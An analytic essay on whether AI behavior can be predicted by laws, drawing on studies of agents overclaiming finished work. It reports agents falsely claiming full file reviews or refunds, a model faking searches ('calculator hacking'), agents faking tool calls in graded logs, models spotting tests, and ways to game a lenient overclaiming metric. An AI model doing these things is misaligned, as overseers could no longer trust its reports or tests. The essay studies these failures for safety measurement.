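Developers would most like to predict how a model will act in situations that its training did not cover. Anthropic's recent experience is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model can misbehave. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the test situations were very different from the training. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

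Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score too, but it did not improve the results of separate audits. Two models could therefore have similar test scores but behave differently elsewhere, depending on how they had learned to pass the test. Ruan and colleagues could predict one capability score from others even when developers had used different training recipes, but for this kind of behavior, whether a good score on one test predicts the result of another depends on the recipe.

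In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from experience, without a measured rate. It is consistent with the success with ethical advice, since some training can carry over even if most does not. *Teaching Claude Why* compared kinds of training by trying each one and measuring the result. Anthropic had no published formula for predicting which kind would carry over, or to which situations.

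## What would a law of behavior need?

A law of behavior would predict how often a trained model does a specified thing under specified conditions. To pass the five tests, it would need a behavior that every laboratory counts the same way, and variables for the model's post-training and the situation in which people use it. Nobody has such a law, but OpenAI has come closest. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the true rates, but overall they did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

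### Agreeing on what to count

Measurements of behavior are less standardized than measurements of pressure, for which any two good gauges give the same reading. Several groups have studied false reports of completed work by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as file search. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as overclaiming if its final report describes work that the record of its actions shows it did not do. This definition requires no guess about the agent's intentions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) instead compares the report with the result. For example, an agent produces a false success if it announces a refund but the database has no record of one.

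A run can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose an agent skips one of 40 files, finds every defect anyway and reports a full review. It has overclaimed, although the task succeeded. Another agent orders a refund, gets a confirmation and tells the customer. If the payment system then drops the refund, this is a false success but not an overclaim.

Even one team's data can support opposite rankings. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review tasks, 20 times each. These are the results of 100 runs for two of the models:

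| | Claude Opus 5 | Grok-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 39 | 18 |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 25 | 20 |
| Did not mention the gap | 0 | 54 |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 36 | 8 |

Claude Opus 5 made far more false claims than Grok-4.6. But if silence about the gap also counts as misleading, Grok-4.6 misled the user in 62 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 36. A law has to specify which of these rates it predicts.

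The choice of grader matters too. Advani asked five AI judges, with five kinds of prompt, to tell false successes from real ones in customer-service conversations. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the judges took confident closing words as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. Smyth and colleagues used the log to determine which files an agent had opened, and used an AI judge only to classify what the report claimed.

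### Variables for the model and its situation

Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were more honest about incomplete work, so scale seems to matter little for this behavior.

The situation matters much more. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models were tested after a tool had visibly failed, and 22.8 percent of their responses falsely reported success. For three of the models, the rate was 85 percent when the prompt forced a choice between set answers and close to zero when the prompt was neutral. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, which differed between the two kinds of prompt. Advani found that false successes made up 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently.

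Post-training is harder to turn into a variable. A list of training steps describes the model's history, but a path-independent law can depend only on the model's present state. One option is to measure a trait of the finished model, such as how often it admits failure on a standard set of short, impossible tasks. Two models with the same score should then behave alike in the same situation, however their developers trained them.

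It also helps to separate ability from honesty. If c is the probability that an agent completes the work, and m is the probability that it misleads the user when it does not, the overall rate of misleading reports is

F = (1 − c) × m

In the experiments of Smyth and colleagues, 67.9 percent of runs were incomplete and 80.4 percent of those were misleading, so F, the share of all runs that were both, was about 55 percent. When they required Claude models to delegate work to other agents, more runs covered every file, but a larger share of the incomplete runs were misleading. A formula fitted directly to F would mix these opposite effects.

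### A warning at the edge of the domain

The Reynolds number, which Simon and colleagues give as an example from physics, is a good indicator of where a law may stop applying. An engineer calculates it from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. Above roughly 2,000, smooth flow can become turbulent. Nobody can calculate the turbulent motion in detail, but the engineer knows before turning on the pump that the equations for smooth flow may fail.

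OpenAI's forecasts suggest that similar caution applies to behavior. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and replaced the last response with one from the new model. They used the rate of misbehavior in these simulated responses as their forecast of the real rate. Their worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

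Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that worked differently. Williams and colleagues found this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rate. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Before a release, a developer could make the same comparison for the current model, whose real rate is known. If the simulated rate is far from the real one, the forecast for the next model is outside its domain.

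### A trial law for false reports

A research team could try to find a law for m, the share of incomplete runs in which an agent misleads the user. The log determines whether the work is incomplete, and both false claims and silence count as misleading. A simple starting formula is

ln[m/(1 − m)] = a − b·h + k·ln t + g·f

Here h is the share of short, impossible tasks on which the model admits failure, and t is the number of hours that a skilled person would need for the real task. The variable f is 1 if the prompt forces a choice between set answers and 0 otherwise. The team would fit the constants a, b, k and g. Nobody has done this, but invented values of 2, 4, 0.5 and 2 show how the formula would work:

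| Admits failure on short tasks (h) | Hours of work (t) | Forced choice (f) | Misleading reports (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 | no | 74% |
| 0.9 | 8 | no | 36% |
| 0.9 | 8 | yes | 81% |

The team could fit the formula to small models, because they show the behavior too. For example, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters misled the user in 47 of its 57 incomplete runs. The team might post-train small models with six different recipes, fit the constants to the results from five, and predict the results from the sixth. If the prediction was accurate, the team could move on to a much larger model.

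A law of behavior would need data from many different tasks. Suppose the true rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An average over five tasks then has a standard error of 11 points, however often the agent repeats them. With 100 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they designed to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Their rates therefore do not apply to agents' work in general.

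Before training the new model, the team would publish the formula, its constants, the grader and a prediction, for example 36 percent with a 95 percent interval from 28 to 45. It would keep the test tasks secret until afterwards. It would also record the forecast that assumes no change. Williams and colleagues beat that forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They beat it more often when rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, on 8 of 11 kinds. The left-out recipe should therefore be different enough that the rate is likely to change.

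Three kinds of result would count against the law:

- *Missed forecasts.* A correct law would still miss one 95 percent interval in 20. But it would miss two or more out of five independent forecasts only about 2 percent of the time, so two misses would be good grounds for rejecting it.
- *Different rates at equal values.* If two models have the same h but very different values of m on the same tasks and prompts, a variable is missing.
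- *A failed intervention.* The team could train a model directly on short, impossible tasks until h rises. If m stays the same, h is only a barometer needle.

An intervention to change a model's behavior may fail. Smyth and colleagues report that after OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete file reviews. Nobody has measured the same models without the honesty training, so this is not a clean test of its effect.

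### Three million trials without a failure

For a dangerous behavior, a developer may need to show that the rate is below one in a million. Testing alone can do this only with a very large number of trials. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

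(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. A thousand trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 percent. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

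These trials must also resemble real use, and the grader must be almost perfect. A grader that wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 trials would produce 300 false alarms in three million. Each new model would need its own three million trials unless the developer had a reason to carry over results from the old one.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing of such software would take impractically long. By the same arithmetic, showing that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

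Prior evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use all the information they have, since a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions. Suppose experience with earlier models is equivalent to a million trials without a failure. Another 100,000 such trials then give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 370,000, compared with one in 33,000 from the new trials alone. But the earlier experience counts only if the new model behaves like the old ones, and justifying that assumption would require a law that transfers between training recipes.

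A law of behavior would have to describe how the risk of a harmful response varies between queries, not just the average rate. The average is 0.1 percent if every query has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful response, but also if one query in a thousand always produces one and the others never do. In the second case, anyone who finds such a query can repeat the harm at will.

Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting the worst response does this for the riskiest queries. It underestimated the worst risk in 34 percent of forecasts, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. The law's stated domain would include their method's assumption that later queries resemble the test queries.

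Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used small transformers to test two other ways of estimating very small risks. One searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected for having chosen them deliberately. The other fitted a distribution to the scores the network computes before it chooses a token, then extended it to rare cases. Both worked better than random sampling, and the search worked best.

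### Relations that break when people use them

A law about trained models would be less stable than Boyle's law, because developers would use it to decide how to train the next model. Gas molecules behave the same way whether or not anyone uses Boyle's law.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. In the file-review experiments, Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose a lenient rule that counted a file as opened if the agent's tools had displayed at least one line found only in that file. If developers rewarded agents for a low rate of overclaiming under this rule, agents could learn to display one such line from every file. The measured rate would fall to zero, but the reviews would be no better. Even without such a reward, 17.8 percent of the runs that opened every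 file covered less than half of the lines.

Agents may also interfere with their logs. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which agents expected a grader to inspect their logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A law based on logs would need logs that the agent cannot alter.

Optimization against a measure can follow a pattern. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts how far developers can optimize against an imperfect reward before the true reward falls. But they could fit the formula only because they had a stand-in for the true reward, which developers often lack.

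Robert Lucas raised a related problem in a 1976 critique of economic forecasting. The constants in a forecasting model partly reflect how people respond to current policy, so a new policy can change them. Suppose people have long expected 2 percent inflation, and in past data unemployment was 5 percent when inflation was 2 percent and 4 percent when inflation was 4 percent. A government raises inflation to 4 percent to create jobs. Unemployment falls at first, but the old relation held only while people expected 2 percent inflation. Once they expect 4 percent and adjust their wages and prices, unemployment returns to 5 percent.

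In the trial law, k describes how much more often agents mislead the user on longer tasks. If a team measured k while developers were rewarding reports that looked finished, k could change once the developers start checking those reports. Lucas's remedy was to build models on things that a new policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences. A team could instead include the policy as a variable, such as the share of training tasks on which graders compare the report with the log, and vary it in the experiments.

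Models can also change their behavior when they are tested. METR's *Notes* of November 2026 reports that recent models can increasingly tell tests of alignment from tests of capability. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a law fitted to test results will underestimate misbehavior in real use. Simulations based on real conversations, like OpenAI's, reduce this problem.

### Would a theory of averages be enough?

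Simon and colleagues expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would predict average results rather than bound the worst case. They are optimistic partly because the network quantities that follow laws are mostly aggregates over many weights and examples.

This argument is weaker for a single behavior. Suppose the loss is an average over 10,000 equally important skills, and each skill's contribution varies independently by 50 percent between recipes. The average then varies by only 0.5 percent. The rate of a single behavior isn't averaged with others, so it still varies by 50 percent. Running more tests measures that rate more precisely but does not make it vary less between recipes.

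Their argument from universality applies better. They reason that when very different networks behave alike, the cause should lie in what the networks share, so a simple explanation may exist. The 12 models in the file-review experiments came from several developers, yet all of them misled the user in more than half of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this happens because post-training rewards the appearance of completed work. They did not test this, and any explanation based on a common cause would still have to account for why Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the unfinished work while Claude Opus 5 made false claims.

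Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to explain behavior on its own. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal parts) to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that each internal feature is active on only a small share of inputs. Learning mechanics could show when this is true and how training forms such features. For false reports, interpretability researchers might find where an agent represents that it has not read a file, and learning mechanics might explain why training fails to make the report depend on that information.

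*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about the paper, is more skeptical, finding the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case that the theory will be useful. The main practical success it recognizes is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, which it says people could also have found by experiment or with simple models. It also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in a particular network, let alone auditing one. For a law of behavior, this would matter only if networks with the same measurable aggregates behaved differently, as happened when models trained with the same recipe learned different grammatical rules.

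A reader's comment on the post notes that almost any substance can behave like a gas, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks depends on the particular piece. Engineers still have a law for fracture. The stress that breaks a brittle part is proportional to 1/√a, where a is the length of its critical crack, so a crack four times as long halves the strength. The constant of proportionality is a property of the material, but an inspector has to measure a on each part. A law of behavior might work the same way, with interpretability providing the measurement for each network.

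*You Are What You Eat* (2025) goes further, arguing that a network's internal structure determines its behavior, including how well it is aligned, and that alignment therefore requires a deep understanding of how data shapes that structure. The conclusion does not follow from this premise alone, since people could use Boyle's law without knowing about molecules.

The argument is stronger for situations outside the range of past tests. As Smyth and colleagues point out, a model that always finished its training tasks could have learned either to do the work or to claim that it had done it. Both lessons would produce the same behavior until a task took too much work to finish. No formula fitted to the training tasks could distinguish them, but examining the network might.

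To support the need for theory, Hoogland (2025) argues in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that engineers needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters. But engineers also made boilers safer by measuring the strength of materials, testing boilers under pressure, fitting safety valves, and building boilers to withstand several times their working pressure. This suggests that a rough law of behavior could be enough if developers leave a large margin for error.

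With a fivefold margin, OpenAI's forecast would have allowed for up to 8.5 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was four times that. A 25-fold margin would have covered it. A developer could accept a margin that large for an annoying but harmless behavior and correct any remaining errors after release.

Safety margins are less reliable when someone is looking for the weak point. People who want to misuse a model look for queries that get around its safeguards, whereas truck drivers crossing a bridge are not trying to find its weakest beam.

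Engineers also add backup systems, which help most when they fail independently. Two checks that each miss one case in a thousand will together miss one in a million only if their errors are unrelated. Butler and Finelli identify independent failure as the key assumption behind backup versions of software. AI monitors may not meet this assumption, because the confident language that can mislead a user also misled Advani's AI judges.

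For rare disasters, a margin also makes the evidence harder to collect. If the acceptable rate is one in a million and the margin is a factor of 25, the forecast rate has to be below one in 25 million. Establishing that by testing alone would take 75 million trials without a failure.
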